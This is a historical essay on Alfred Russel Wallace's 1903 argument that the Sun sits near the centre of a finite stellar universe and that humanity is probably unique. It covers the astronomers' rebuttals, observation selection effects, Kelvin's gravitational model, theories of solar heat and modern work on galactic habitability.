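# Alfred Russel Wallace's Man's Place in the Universe and the anthropic principle

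## Wallace's thesis and the evidence for a central Sun

Alfred Russel Wallace (1823–1913) was a British naturalist who worked out the theory of natural selection independently of Charles Darwin. He had no secondary schooling. He worked as a land surveyor, then collected specimens in the Amazon basin and, from 1854 to 1862, in the Malay Archipelago. From there he sent Darwin the essay that pushed Darwin to finish *On the Origin of Species* (Smith, 2007, *Wallace, Alfred Russel*). In 1903, at eighty, Wallace published his argument that the Sun lies near the centre of a finite universe of stars, that Earth alone meets the conditions for higher life, and that humanity is therefore probably unique. Because he tied the structure of the whole universe to the conditions that produced human beings, historians now link him to anthropic reasoning, which asks how the conditions observers need in order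 to exist affect what they see.

While writing new chapters on astronomy for *The Wonderful Century*, his survey of nineteenth-century science, Wallace noticed that one authority after another placed the Sun in the plane of the Milky Way and close to its centre. His article *Man's Place in the Universe* (1903) appeared in March in the *Fortnightly Review* of London and *The Independent* of New York. Two professional astronomers replied in April, both using Wallace's title: H. H. Turner (1903), professor of astronomy at Oxford, in the *Fortnightly*, and E. Walter Maunder (1903), of the Royal Observatory at Greenwich, in the magazine *Knowledge*. Wallace responded in September, giving up some of his arguments from physics, and by the end of the year he had expanded the article into a book, *Man's Place in the Universe* (third edition, 1904). He answered the book's critics in *Does Man Exist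 in Other Worlds?* (1903), published in the *Daily Mail* of 12 November, and added an appendix on evolution to the book in 1904.

The argument has six steps:

1. The stars are finite in number and form one system, the stellar universe, with the Milky Way as its boundary.
2. The Sun lies in the central plane of the Milky Way and near the middle of that plane.
3. The Sun also lies deep inside a globular group of stars, the solar cluster, which has nearly the same centre as the Milky Way.
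4. A central position favours the long, steady conditions that life needs, and may be essential to them.
5. No other planet of the Solar System can support higher life, and the same combination of conditions is very unlikely to recur around other stars.
6. Humanity is therefore probably the only intelligent life in the stellar universe.

Wallace thought the coincidence of steps 2 and 3 with humanity's existence was too striking to be chance. He allowed that it might be, but he plainly preferred the view that a Mind had intended the result.

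### The plurality of worlds

The opposite belief, that many planets have inhabitants, was called the plurality of worlds. Wallace traced its popularity to Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds* (1686), which was translated into all the main European languages, and he counted William and John Herschel among the later believers. People supported the belief largely on theological grounds, arguing that a wise Creator would not make worlds and leave them empty.

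William Whewell, the Cambridge philosopher of science, broke with this consensus in an anonymous essay of 1853. He called Earth's orbit the temperate zone of the Solar System and argued that the planets nearer the Sun were too hot for water and the outer ones too fluid for terrestrial life. He also argued that a favourable position does not guarantee inhabitants, since the Moon is as well placed as Earth in relation to the Sun and has none. The Scottish physicist David Brewster answered him in *More Worlds than One*, largely by asking what moons and atmospheres could be for if no creature enjoyed them. He reasoned that Jupiter must have inhabitants because it had four moons to light it. Wallace thought this argument assumed what it was meant to prove.

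Richard Proctor, an English astronomer and popular writer, made an argument that was harder for Wallace to answer. Proctor had at first shared Brewster's presumption, but in *Our Place among Infinities* he argued from probabilities. He reasoned that life has occupied a small part of Earth's history, and humanity perhaps less than a thousandth of it, so the odds are perhaps hundreds to one against any particular habitable planet being in its living stage now. Proctor still concluded that inhabited worlds might be very numerous, because he took the universe to be practically infinite, and even a tiny fraction of its planets would be a great many. But if the number of stars is finite, which was Wallace's first premise, long enough odds can leave only one inhabited planet.

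### Are the stars finite in number?

Astronomers grade stars by magnitude, and each step up the scale means a star about two and a half times fainter. Wallace reported that the number of stars roughly triples at each step, and that some 200,000 are of the ninth magnitude or brighter. If the tripling continued to the seventeenth magnitude, the faintest that the telescopes of 1903 could reach, there should be about 1,400 million stars, but astronomers estimated that no more than 100 million were visible. Photographs seemed to support this pattern. A three-hour exposure recorded more stars than anyone could see through the telescope, but longer exposures added fewer and fewer. Wallace inferred that the instruments were reaching the edge of the system of stars.

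If stars were evenly spread through clear space, the count should quadruple with each magnitude. A star one magnitude fainter than an otherwise identical star is about 1.6 times as far away, and a sphere 1.6 times as wide has four times the volume. A lower ratio means either that the stars thin out or that something dims them. In the same year, Edward Pickering of Harvard attributed a similar shortfall to dimming. He suggested, as van der Kruit (2014) reports in *Lessons from the Milky Way*, that space absorbs 0.18 magnitude of starlight in every ten parsecs (a parsec is 3.26 light-years). His figure was far too high, but absorption was the right kind of cause. Maunder also pointed to the instruments. Larger telescope lenses absorb more light, and photographic plates respond less than proportionally to very faint light, so long exposures would show fewer faint stars than expected.

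In the book Wallace offered a further check, based on the total light of the stars. Each magnitude contains about 3.5 times as many stars as the one before, and these stars are about 2.5 times fainter, so together they give about 1.4 times as much light. Wallace took the light of all the stars down to magnitude 9.5 as one-eightieth of full moonlight, and stated that continuing the series to magnitude 17.5 would bring the total to at least seven times moonlight. The observed total was about one-twentieth of moonlight. But his arithmetic is wrong, because eight steps at that rate multiply the light by about sixteen, to one-fifth of moonlight. The observed light is therefore about four times less than the series predicts, rather than 140 times less as Wallace thought.

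The dark gaps in the Milky Way, such as the Coalsack in the southern sky, looked like more direct evidence. They appear equally black through small and large telescopes. Wallace argued that if the stars went on indefinitely, the light of millions too distant to distinguish would make these gaps glow. The only alternative he considered in the article was a set of long, straight, starless tunnels all pointing at Earth, which he dismissed as absurdly improbable.

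Turner also suggested that an apparent hole in the Milky Way could be a dark cloud in front of it, and a recent discovery supported this. In February 1901 a new star, Nova Persei, flared up. That autumn the Yerkes and Lick observatories photographed wisps of nebula that seemed to be spreading outwards from it. Astronomers concluded that the cloud had been there all along and that the flash was lighting up one part of it after another. This vast nebula gave no light of its own but could reflect light, and so could partly block it. Turner was right about the Coalsack, which is a cloud of dust.

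Wallace took his "most striking proof" from the darkness of the night sky, following the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. The argument divides space into thin spherical shells centred on the Sun, each of thickness *t*. A shell of radius *r* has a volume of about 4π*r*²*t*, so if each unit of space holds *n* stars, the shell holds 4π*r*²*tn* of them. A star of luminosity *L* at that distance delivers *L*/(4π*r*²) of light to each unit of area. When the two are multiplied, *r* cancels, so every shell contributes *ntL* at any distance. An infinite series of shells would give infinite light or, if near stars block the ones behind them, a sky as bright all over as the face of the Sun. In the article, Wallace wrote that starlight weakens in proportion to distance. The shells contribute equally only if it weakens with the square of the distance, as the passage from Newcomb in Wallace's book correctly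 states. The starlight that reaches us is about a six-millionth of sunlight.

Maunder found in Newcomb's text two conditions that Wallace had left out. Newcomb had assumed that no light is lost on the way and that every sufficiently large region of space contains at least one star. In 1900 Maunder had complained that a magazine article by Newcomb tacitly assumed evenly spread stars; the conditions appear in the book Newcomb published the next year. The Milky Way shows that the stars are not evenly spread in direction, and Maunder saw no reason to assume that they are in distance. This objection invalidates the mathematical proof. If the density of stars falls off as 1/*r*², each shell holds the same number of stars, so the total number is still infinite, but the light from each shell shrinks as 1/*r*² and the sum stays finite.

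Turner and Maunder both argued that if bright stars go on for ever, so do dark ones, and an endless series of dark bodies would completely block distant starlight. Wallace had a good answer to the simplest form of this argument. In an infinite universe every line of sight ends on some body, and the sky's brightness depends on how many of those bodies shine. W. H. S. Monck, an Irish astronomer whose letter Wallace quoted, calculated that dark stars could outnumber bright ones by fifteen million to one and the sky would still be brighter than it is. This answer works for dark stars of ordinary size but is much weaker against Turner's nebulae, because matter spread out as dust covers far more sky than the same matter packed into globes.

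Wallace therefore tried to show that space is clear. He used Newcomb's list of stars with known parallax, the small yearly shift in a star's position that astronomers use to calculate its distance. He found an average parallax of 0.11 second of arc for 31 bright stars and 0.21 second for 41 fainter ones. A smaller parallax means a greater distance, so the bright stars were on average about twice as far away, which seemed hard to reconcile with any dimming of starlight. But the faint stars on the list were near because astronomers had chosen to measure those that moved quickly across the sky, a sign that they were close. Van der Kruit says Kapteyn chose stars this way for his own early parallaxes.

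Dust could not keep the night sky dark in an infinitely old universe, because starlight would heat the dust until it glowed as brightly as the stars behind it. The modern explanation is that the universe is only about 13.8 billion years old, so light from beyond a certain distance has not had time to arrive. A dark sky is therefore compatible with infinitely many stars, though neither Turner nor Maunder made this objection.

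One part of Wallace's evidence for a limit has held up well. Using a telescope less than three inches across, the Italian astronomer Giovanni Celoria counted almost as many stars near the pole of the Milky Way as William Herschel had with an eighteen-inch reflector. The pole lies at right angles to the plane of the Milky Way, and the stars do run out in that direction, because the Galaxy is a thin disc and the line of sight soon leaves it.

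### Placing the Sun

The Milky Way forms very nearly a great circle, one that cuts the sky into two equal halves. An observer above or below the plane of a ring would see it displaced to one side, as a smaller circle. Wallace concluded that the Sun lies exactly in the plane, and thought it odd that no astronomer had remarked on this. Maunder replied that every astronomer who had discussed the Galaxy had considered it, and that the band was too ragged to justify the word "exactly". In the diagrams in Wallace's book, the Milky Way is 3,600 light-years across. An observer a hundred light-years above the centre of such a ring would see it shifted by only about three degrees, which is small compared with the band's width of ten to thirty degrees. Still, no one disputed that the Sun is close to the plane.

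The case for a central position within the plane rested on symmetry. If the Sun were much nearer one side of the ring, that side should look broader and its stars more widely spaced. John Herschel had thought the southern part nearer because it is brighter, but Wallace objected, correctly, that the brightness of an extended surface does not change with distance. He relied on width instead, and found the band about equally broad in opposite directions. In the book he argued that the Sun must lie within a third of the ring's radius from the centre, since a larger offset would have been noticeable. Maunder, writing again in October 1903, set practically the same limit, saying that the Sun was probably not more than twice as far from one side as from the other. They disagreed about what such a loose limit could prove. Maunder had put the Milky Way at a distance of roughly three hundred light-years.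 At that scale, Alpha Centauri, only four light-years away, was as central as the Sun, and so were hundreds of other stars.

Wallace's evidence for the solar cluster came from proper motion, a star's slow movement across the sky. A large proper motion is a rough sign that a star is near. Wallace compared the stars to ships watched from a mountain top, where near ships seem to move quickly and far ones hardly at all, even if all sail at similar speeds. Newcomb had found that stars with a detectable proper motion are scattered almost uniformly over the sky, with little or no crowding towards the Milky Way. In 1893 the Dutch astronomer Jacobus Kapteyn had used the motions and spectra of more than two thousand stars to infer a roughly spherical cluster, ninety-eight times as dense at the centre as near its outer limits, with the Sun some way from the middle.

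Maunder pointed out that Newcomb had drawn a more modest conclusion from the uniform scatter, that the stars of the Milky Way lie farther off than those whose motion can be detected. The cluster was an addition to that conclusion. Kapteyn himself had abandoned the cluster almost two years before Wallace's article. Wallace reported in a footnote to the book, citing the historian of astronomy Agnes Clerke, that Kapteyn had withdrawn his conclusions in April 1901 because they rested on faulty reasoning about the relation between parallax and proper motion. Wallace still kept the cluster, arguing that Newcomb and others had reached similar results independently.

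Turner asked whether the stellar universe had a centre. Of 91 known stars of a rare spectral type, 70 lay along the Milky Way and the other 21 in the Magellanic Clouds, two bright patches in the southern sky well away from it. Turner compared the whole to a saucepan, whose bowl may have a centre, but nobody can claim a centre for the saucepan while ignoring the handle. Maunder argued that the Clouds were a problem for Wallace either way. If they belong to the Galaxy, the Sun may be neither in its middle plane nor near its centre; if they are separate galaxies, the visible universe extends far beyond the Milky Way. Astronomers have since concluded that the Clouds are separate galaxies.

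Wallace's facts, however, were closer to expert opinion than the tone of these replies suggests. Turner granted that most of them had appeared, stated more tentatively, in Newcomb's 1901 book. He objected mainly to what Wallace inferred from them, arguing that a moving Sun could not stay central and that Wallace had shown no link between the centre and life.

### The Sun's actual position

Astronomers continued to take a nearly central Sun seriously for another fifteen years. In 1915 Kapteyn wrote to the American astronomer George Ellery Hale that his results had the "somewhat startling" consequence that the Solar System must lie in or near the centre of the universe, or at least some local centre (quoted in Paul 1985, *Kapteyn and Statistical Astronomy*). He had given up the idea of a solar cluster but still placed the Sun at or near the centre. In 1920 he and Pieter van Rhijn modelled a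 flattened system in which the stars thinned out in all directions from the Sun. In 1922 he moved the Sun 650 parsecs from the centre, but only to make his theory of stellar motions work.

By then Harlow Shapley, at the Mount Wilson Observatory in California, had mapped the globular clusters, dense balls of stars that surround the Galaxy. He estimated that the centre of their distribution lay 20,000 parsecs from the Sun, in the direction of Sagittarius. This was more than double the true distance, partly because he did not allow for dust. He had persuaded astronomers that space was clear after finding in 1916 that the stars of one remote cluster were much less reddened than Kapteyn's estimate of absorption required.

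Robert Trumpler, of the Lick Observatory, showed in 1930 that the dust existed. He estimated the distances of star clusters in the disc from the brightness of their stars. By those estimates, the farther clusters were systematically larger than the nearer ones. Since clusters had no reason to grow with distance from Earth, Trumpler concluded that dust dimmed the far ones and made them seem more distant, and therefore bigger, than they were. A few years earlier Edwin Hubble had identified variable stars of known luminosity in the Andromeda nebula and shown that it lies far outside the Milky Way, so Wallace's stellar universe was one galaxy among many.

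In 2021 the GRAVITY Collaboration, which tracks stars orbiting the black hole at the Galaxy's centre, measured the Sun's distance from that centre as about 8,280 parsecs, or 27,000 light-years. That is more than seven times the width of the Milky Way in Wallace's diagram, which places the Sun thirty light-years from the middle. Wallace was right that the Sun lies close to the Galaxy's plane, since it is about twenty parsecs away.

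### Why the Sun looked central

The solar cluster was a product of the way astronomers chose the stars. Suppose a catalogue includes only stars that move at least ten seconds of arc in a century, the limit in one of Newcomb's lists. A star crossing the line of sight at a typical 20 kilometres a second qualifies only if it is within about 42 parsecs. This distance is the same in every direction, so the catalogued stars fill a ball centred on the observer. The disc of the Galaxy is several hundred parsecs thick, so the ball fits well inside it and its stars look evenly scattered across the sky, with no crowding towards the Milky Way. The ball also seems denser in the middle, because only the faster stars qualify near its edge. An astronomer on a planet of almost any other star in the disc would find a similar cluster around that star.

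Dust has a similar effect on a larger scale. If stars fill the disc evenly and dust dims them by one magnitude per thousand parsecs, a reasonable round figure for the plane near the Sun, an astronomer who believes that space is clear will overestimate their distances. A star at a true distance of *d* thousand parsecs will seem to be at *d* × 10^(*d*/5) thousand parsecs, so one at 1,000 parsecs seems to be at about 1,600. The error grows with distance and spreads the farther stars over too large a volume, so their density appears to fall in every direction. At apparent distances of 600, 1,600 and 4,000 parsecs, the formula gives 42, 17 and 5 per cent of the density near the Sun. Kapteyn and van Rhijn's 1920 figures, as Paul gives them, were about 60, 20 and 5 per cent. Evenly spread stars dimmed by dust would therefore have produced much the same apparent thinning.

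In Kapteyn's case, there was another cause besides dust. Van der Kruit notes that the 1920 solution let density vary only with distance from the Sun, which in effect assumed that the Sun was at or close to the point of symmetry. But dust also explains the symmetry that impressed Wallace, who was judging mostly by eye. In the plane of the Galaxy, dust blocks the view beyond a few thousand parsecs in every direction and hides the bright centre almost completely in visible light, so observers see only a patch of the disc centred on themselves.

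Both cases are examples of an observation selection effect, a bias in what people observe that comes from their own situation, instruments or existence. Maunder did not know about the dust and did not work out the effect of choosing stars by proper motion, but he stated the general principle in the last sentence of his April review, where he wrote that the limits of human sight and experience "make our view-point seem to be the centre of our horizon".

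## Why a central position was supposed to favour life

A central Sun would be only an astronomical curiosity unless the centre suited life better than other places. Near the end of his article, Wallace asked why a sun on the edge of the Milky Way should not have planets as suitable for life as Earth. He thought that only the greatest mathematical physicists could answer this properly, but in the meantime he offered three suggestions, all about what might go wrong at the edge.

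### Trouble at the edge

Wallace compared the stars of the Milky Way to the molecules of a gas. Collisions in a gas make a few molecules move much faster than the rest, and he supposed that some stars near the boundary would likewise break free of their neighbours, wander into empty space and become "dead and cold". The outer part of the stellar universe, to an unknown depth, would then be too unstable for life.

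Wallace also suspected that gravity might be uneven near the edge of the universe. If pressure acting equally from all sides produces gravity, there should be less pressure on the outer side of a finite universe, and the force of gravity would vary with direction. He called the pressure theory generally accepted, though physicists in 1903 had no agreed explanation of gravity. Finally, he thought newly discovered radiations, such as X-rays and the rays from uranium, might have helped to form living things, but only where they were gentle and steady. Towards the edge, some might be missing and others too strong.

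Turner replied that escaping would not harm a star. Astronomers then believed that the Sun stayed hot by slowly contracting, which did not depend on other stars. If all the others vanished, the Sun would not cool any sooner, and its planets would lose only starlight. He added that Wallace, in his remarks about the edge, had assumed that the ether, the medium then thought to carry light, stops where the visible stars stop. Maunder made fun of the same assumption. Wallace had written that astronomers can see beyond the boundary of a limited universe of "matter and ether", which would be impossible if light needs ether.

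Turner's more damaging objection was that Wallace's argument required some advantage in being at the centre, but Wallace had discussed only the disadvantages of being at the boundary. Even if life is impossible at the boundary, it may be possible everywhere else. In a sphere evenly filled with 100 million stars, ruling out the outer tenth of the radius leaves 73 million, and ruling out the outer half still leaves 12.5 million. Wallace had admitted that he did not know how far inward the disadvantages extended. Turner also noted that Wallace had placed the Sun in a cluster of other suns without asking why those suns should not have inhabited planets too.

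### The Sun's motion

Both critics added that the Sun could not have stayed at the centre for long. It moves among its neighbours at about 20 kilometres a second, so it takes about 15,000 years to travel one light-year. A star with a parallax of *p* seconds of arc is 3.26/*p* light-years away, and the Sun would take about 49,000/*p* years to travel that far.

| Distance | Light-years | Time for the Sun to cover it |
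|---|---|---|
| Alpha Centauri | 4.3 | 65,000 years |
| The Milky Way, by Maunder's estimate | 300 | about 5 million years |
| A star with a parallax of 0.01 second | 326 | 4.9 million years |
| The Milky Way in Wallace's later diagram | 1,800 | 27 million years |
| Newcomb's minimum distance for the boundary | just over 3,000 | 45 million years |

Turner compared these times with the 50 to 100 million years that Earth had been habitable, according to the geologists' estimates he used. Wallace seemed to count stars with a parallax of 0.01 second among the remoter ones. On that scale, the Sun had been in the outskirts, where Wallace thought life impossible, less than five million years ago. Even on Newcomb's much larger scale, the Sun had crossed a great part of the system while life was developing. Wallace had insisted that life needs steady conditions for scores or perhaps hundreds of millions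 of years, but the longer that period was, the farther the Sun must have travelled.

In private he took the point seriously. On 20 June 1903 he wrote to J. R. Collins, who had sent him photographs of the nebula around Nova Persei. In this letter, which the Royal Astronomical Society of Canada has published as *A letter from Alfred Russell Wallace to J.R. Collins*, he called the astronomers' criticisms very weak but admitted "one real difficulty", which was that he could not show that the Sun had kept a stable position while life developed. The Sun and stars might all be moving in orbits, but he could not find a probable centre of attraction. He asked Collins to tell him at once of "even a suggestion" of a possible orbit, because he meant to begin printing the book the next month.

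This doubt does not appear in *Our Relation to the Milky Way*, the chapter that answers the objection. Wallace argued there that astronomers work out the Sun's motion by comparing it with many stars, which they assume move at random. If large groups of stars drift together, the result depends on which stars the astronomer chooses. W. W. Campbell of the Lick Observatory had said that a suitable choice could reverse the Sun's calculated direction. This was a fair warning about the measurement, but it gave no reason to think that the Sun stays near the centre.

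Wallace also argued that no star can move in a straight line among millions of others, because their gravity must bend its path. He accused both critics of treating straight-line motion as a certainty. But Maunder had begun his sentence with "If this pace has been maintained in a straight line", and Wallace left out that condition when he quoted him.

The Sun does follow a curved path, circling the distant centre of the Galaxy in about 220 million years. Its speed of 20 kilometres a second is relative to neighbouring stars making the same circuit. But Wallace needed the Sun to have a small orbit near the middle of the stars, which required a mass there large enough to keep it in orbit.

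### The September reply

In his September reply in the *Fortnightly Review*, Wallace agreed that nobody can prove or disprove anything about what exists in infinite space, and asked only which way the evidence pointed. In November, the *Methodist Review*'s anonymous *Summary of the Reviews and Magazines* (1903) reported Wallace's defence that he had never attempted a proof. But in March he had called his evidence for a finite universe a proof, and "altogether conclusive".

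He then withdrew two of his three suggestions about the edge. Maunder, reviewing the reply in October, quoted him as saying that there was "probably no justification" for the idea of stars escaping from the system, and that the variation of gravity was a similar "unfounded notion". C. W. Saleeby, a physician and popular writer on science, added in *An Impossible Task* (1903) that Wallace had excused the article as written "somewhat hastily". Wallace conceded nothing about the Sun's motion, arguing that nobody had shown it to be in a straight line and that the Sun might be revolving round the centre. Saleeby answered that Wallace had to prove this before basing anything on it.

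Maunder called the reply an "unconditional surrender". He said the two withdrawn ideas had been Wallace's only arguments against life in the outer regions, and that Wallace was now claiming the right to keep his conclusions until someone disproved them. Maunder overlooked the argument from radiation, to which Wallace returned in the book. The *Methodist Review* summary records that Wallace had also promised to explain in the book why only a central position could provide the conditions for life. Still, Maunder was right about the state of the argument in September, when Wallace held to his conclusion although it had lost most of its support and he had not yet published the replacement.

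### Did a central position matter to human worth?

Most people who read about the article in 1903 were not following the astronomy. The general and religious press took it as a claim about human importance. Wallace had invited this reading by opening with sceptics who mocked the idea that the Creator of so many suns should care about one small planet, and by conceding that theologians had found no adequate answer.

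Saleeby attacked this connection in March in *A Chain—or a Spur?* (1903), which appeared, like his later piece, in the weekly *The Academy and Literature*. He called Wallace's article worthless in itself and interesting only as a study of a mind using the wrong methods. If beasts or blackguards lived on the central planet, he wrote, the people of Earth would still be worth more than they were. A letter in *Knowledge* (1903) made the same point more kindly. Its writer welcomed Wallace's sense of the dignity of man, but thought that an off-centre position would not diminish it. This objection does not affect Wallace's biological argument, since life might need a central position whether or not the position confers any honour, but it does remove much of the reason for wanting his conclusion to be true.

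The reviewer in *The Spectator* of 7 March complained that Wallace had argued about so immense a problem without first defining his chief term. *The Watchman*, a Boston religious paper, predicted that the article would "command universal attention", though it took its account of the argument from a cable despatch to a New York newspaper. The *Methodist Review* writer was equally friendly and called the naturalist an "eminent astronomer". He wished that Wallace could be let loose on the "apostles of 'the cosmic chill'", meaning people who found the size of the universe depressing. The hostile notices left the stronger impression, and when *The Spectator* reviewed the book in January 1904, its critic recalled the article's "hostile reception".

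### Kelvin's thousand million suns

In the final chapters Wallace stopped arguing from the disadvantages of a position near the edge and relied mainly on the claim that only suns near the centre last long enough and stay steady enough for life to develop. He still thought that radiation from the stars might affect living things, and cited measurements by the physicist G. M. Minchin, whose photoelectric cell had detected the light of single stars. Vega gave about 1/162,000 of the light of a candle ten feet away. Since fainter stars than Vega leave images on a photographic plate in two or three hours, Wallace suggested that leaves exposed to the whole sky for months might respond too. That would show at most that starlight has some effect on life, not that life needs it, and Wallace himself called the idea highly speculative.

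Wallace used an article by the physicist Lord Kelvin in the *Philosophical Magazine* for January 1902. Kelvin imagined a sphere 3,215 light-years in radius, containing matter equal to 1,000 million suns, evenly spread and initially at rest, and calculated how fast gravity would set it moving. Inside a uniform sphere of mass *M* and radius *R*, the pull at a distance *r* from the centre is *GMr*/*R*³, where *G* is the gravitational constant. The pull is zero at the centre and grows in proportion to distance. If the pull at the edge stayed constant for 25 million years, a star there would reach about 70 miles a second. Wallace reported that in Kelvin's model many stars would by then be moving at twelve to twenty miles a second and some at more than seventy, in general agreement with the measured speeds. Ten times as much matter would have made them move much too fast.

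Left to itself, such a sphere would be a bad place for life. Matter would rush in from every side and collide violently at the centre, which Wallace admitted would then be the least stable region. He avoided this by supposing that most of the matter had gathered into the Milky Way, which revolved as a ring and so did not fall inwards. The little that remained inside collected slowly into the solar cluster. Wallace placed the Sun about thirty light-years from the cluster's centre, at the outer margin of its dense core, and supposed that it revolved round that centre with the other stars. Meanwhile a thin stream of matter kept falling through the gaps in the Milky Way towards the middle, and some of it struck the Sun and kept it hot.

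This arrangement answered the objection about motion, since the Sun would orbit the centre instead of moving past it. But the orbit does not fit Kelvin's figures. By the rule above, a star thirty light-years from the centre would have gained less than one mile a second in 25 million years, and the Sun moves at about twelve. A circular orbit of that size at that speed would require the cluster to have roughly 800,000 times the Sun's mass within thirty light-years of its centre, while Kelvin's even spread puts about 800 suns there.

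Wallace supposed that the cluster's core was very dense and perhaps full of dark stars. He thought Kelvin's numbers allowed for this, because he gave the average distance between Kelvin's stars as 300 million million miles, while the nearest star to the Sun is only 26 million million miles away. But 1,000 million stars spread through the sphere would be about 30 million million miles apart, so Wallace's figure is ten times too large. With the correct figure, the Sun's neighbourhood is not unusually crowded, and there is no support for extra mass in the core.

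The new model also gave up the article's claim that Earth's position made it unique. Wallace wrote that infalling matter would prolong the heat of the Sun and "probably of many others" in about the same position. He excluded the Milky Way itself because of its crowding, collisions and new stars, but estimates of the solar cluster ranged from a few hundred stars to many thousands. The favoured place was now a region with many suns, so he had in effect accepted Turner's logical point. His case for Earth's uniqueness now had to rest on the special conditions of Earth itself.

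### What keeps the Sun hot

Wallace hoped that matter falling into the Sun from outside would explain how it could have shone for as long as geologists required. They estimated that the rocks that contain fossils had taken about 200 million years to form. Kelvin, who thought the Sun's heat came from contraction, allowed probably less than 50 million years and at most 100 million. Robert Ball, professor of astronomy at Cambridge, set a lower limit in a preface to a later issue of *The Earth's Beginning*, writing that contraction could not have kept the Sun at its present brightness for much more than twenty million years.

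The amount of matter required is too great. A kilogram of matter that falls into the Sun from far away releases about 1.9 × 10¹¹ joules, and the Sun radiates 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second. To supply that heat, 2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms would have to fall in each second, which is the mass of Earth about every 95 years and three times the mass of the Sun in 100 million years. Supplying even a third of the heat over that period would take as much matter as the Sun contains. Wallace emphasised the speed that matter would gain on its way from the remote outer regions, but a speed of 70 miles a second adds only about three per cent to the energy that the Sun's own pull provides.

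According to the modern editor of Kelvin's 1887 lecture *The Sun's Heat*, nobody could have explained the Sun's heat correctly before physicists discovered the structure of the atom. In 1920 the British astronomer Arthur Eddington proposed that the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, and by 1939 Hans Bethe had worked out the main nuclear reactions. This fusion converts about 0.7 per cent of the hydrogen's mass into energy. If a tenth of the Sun's mass fuses, the Sun can shine at its present rate for about ten thousand million years, of which about 4,600 million have passed. The geologists therefore had far more time than they had asked for. The Sun also needs no fuel from outside, so a similar star would shine just as long at the edge of the Galaxy as at the centre.

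### The galactic habitable zone

Astronomers still ask which parts of the Galaxy suit life best. In 2001 Guillermo Gonzalez, Donald Brownlee and Peter Ward named the suitable part the galactic habitable zone. Rocky planets need elements heavier than helium, which stars produce and which become scarcer with distance from the centre. Nearer the centre, where stars are crowded, a planet is at greater risk from exploding stars and from other stars passing close by. Neither of their reasons concerns how long a sun can shine. Wallace's reasons for excluding the Milky Way, its crowding and its new stars, resemble the second, although the disc he excluded contains the Sun.

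Charles Lineweaver, Yeshe Fenner and Brad Gibson modelled these effects in 2004 and placed the zone in a ring between 7,000 and 9,000 parsecs from the centre. The Sun, at about 8,280, is well inside it. However, Nikos Prantzos argued in 2008 that astronomers knew too little about the dangers to draw any boundary, and that the whole disc might be suitable. In 2011 Michael Gowanlock, David Patton and Sabine McConnell found that most habitable planets should lie in the inner Galaxy, because the number of stars there more than makes up for the explosions. Riccardo Spinelli and colleagues concluded in 2021 that the best region over the past four billion years has been between 2,000 and 8,000 parsecs from the centre.

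Some of this work therefore favours the inner Galaxy over the Sun's neighbourhood, but none of it singles out the centre as Wallace did. Even the narrow ring proposed in 2004 contains billions of stars. Stars also do not necessarily stay in the zone where they formed, because the Galaxy's spiral arms can shift their orbits inwards or outwards. The Sun contains more heavy elements than is usual for nearby stars of its age, and in 1996 Roland Wielen, Burkhard Fuchs and Christian Dettbarn inferred from this that it formed about 6,600 parsecs from the centre and has since moved outwards.

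## The conditions for life on Earth and the odds against a second humanity

Once Wallace conceded that other suns might last as long as ours, his case for a unique humanity depended on planets. In 1903 he argued that no other planet is likely to meet all the conditions for life that Earth meets. In 1904 he added that even on a second Earth, evolution would almost certainly not produce human beings again.

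### What life needs

Earlier writers could answer objections about heat, cold or drought by supposing that other worlds had different elements with different properties. Wallace replied in the article that astronomers using the spectroscope, which identifies elements by the lines they leave in light, had found the same elements in the Sun, the stars and the nebulae as on Earth. He inferred that life anywhere must use the same materials and follow the same laws.

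The *Spectator* reviewer of January 1904 did not accept this, because he or she thought the evidence from starlight was fragmentary. The reviewer also noticed that Wallace had quoted a mathematician's doubts about Newton's law of gravity when they helped him explain fast-moving stars. Wallace was inconsistent, but he was right about the facts, since astronomers have found the same elements and laws in very distant galaxies. The reviewer also objected that Wallace had nowhere shown that there can be only one physical basis of life, and this objection has held up better.

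Higher organisms pass liquids and gases through fine vessels, so their water has to stay liquid. Wallace set the temperature limits at 0 and about 75 °C in the article and at 0 and 40 °C in the book. He thought a planet had to stay within them for millions of years, perhaps hundreds of millions. His test was whether life could have developed on a planet, which is much harder to meet than the test other writers had used, whether the planet could support life now.

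Wallace used fossils to show that Earth had passed this test. Rocks in Greenland, at 70° north, contain fossils of 137 plant species, including oaks, vines and walnuts, and the prints of raindrops in Carboniferous shale look like prints in modern mud. Life has continued without a break, but through much harsher changes than Wallace thought it could survive. Between about 720 and 635 million years ago, ice sheets twice reached the tropics and may have covered nearly the whole planet. The ancestors of animals survived this, and animals diversified afterwards.

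### From five conditions to nine

The article lists five conditions for life: a suitable distance from the Sun, a dense enough atmosphere, oceans over most of the surface, great depth in those oceans, and a constant supply of dust in the air. The book lists nine: distance from the Sun, mass, the tilt of the axis, the amount of water compared with land, the distribution of land and water, the permanence of that distribution, the atmosphere, dust, and atmospheric electricity.

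Of Wallace's conditions, distance from the Sun has held up best. A planet at half Earth's distance receives four times the heat, and one at twice the distance receives a quarter. Astronomers now call the range of orbits where water can stay liquid the habitable zone. The tilt of a planet's axis matters less than Wallace supposed. He argued that an axis lying in the plane of the orbit, like that of Uranus, would bring unbearable seasons, and that an upright axis would let polar ice spread. But Darren Williams and David Pollard simulated steeply tilted planets in 2003 and found that most Earth-like ones should still suit life.

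A planet keeps a gas only if it has enough mass for its gravity to hold the fastest molecules, and lighter molecules move faster. Using calculations by the physicist G. Johnstone Stoney, Wallace argued that a planet needs at least a quarter of Earth's mass to keep water vapour, and nearly Earth's full mass to keep enough air. He also set an upper limit, arguing that a planet with twice Earth's mass would attract twice the water but have only about 50% more surface, so the sea would cover everything.

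Small planets lose their air more easily, but temperature matters as well as mass. Saturn's cold moon Titan has about one forty-fourth of Earth's mass, yet its air is denser at the surface than Earth's. The supply of water depends on how a planet forms, so a planet with twice the mass need not have twice the water. Wallace thought that Earth would be buried in snow if it had only half its present air. But in 2016, Sanjoy Som and colleagues inferred from gas bubbles in ancient lava that air pressure 2.7 billion years ago was less than half of today's, at a time when Earth had liquid water and microbes.

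Oceans even out temperature. A cubic foot of water that cools by one degree can warm more than 3,000 cubic feet of air by one degree, and currents carry tropical heat towards the poles. Wallace also needed the ocean basins to be permanent, because all life on land would have drowned if continents and oceans had kept changing places. To explain the basins he adopted a theory of the geologist Osmond Fisher, based on work by the astronomer George Darwin. In this theory the Moon broke away from a molten, rapidly spinning Earth, which created the Pacific basin, and the loss of a smaller piece from the other side created the Atlantic basin. Darwin thought it nearly certain that no other satellite had formed in this way, so Wallace could argue that life on land depended on a unique accident.

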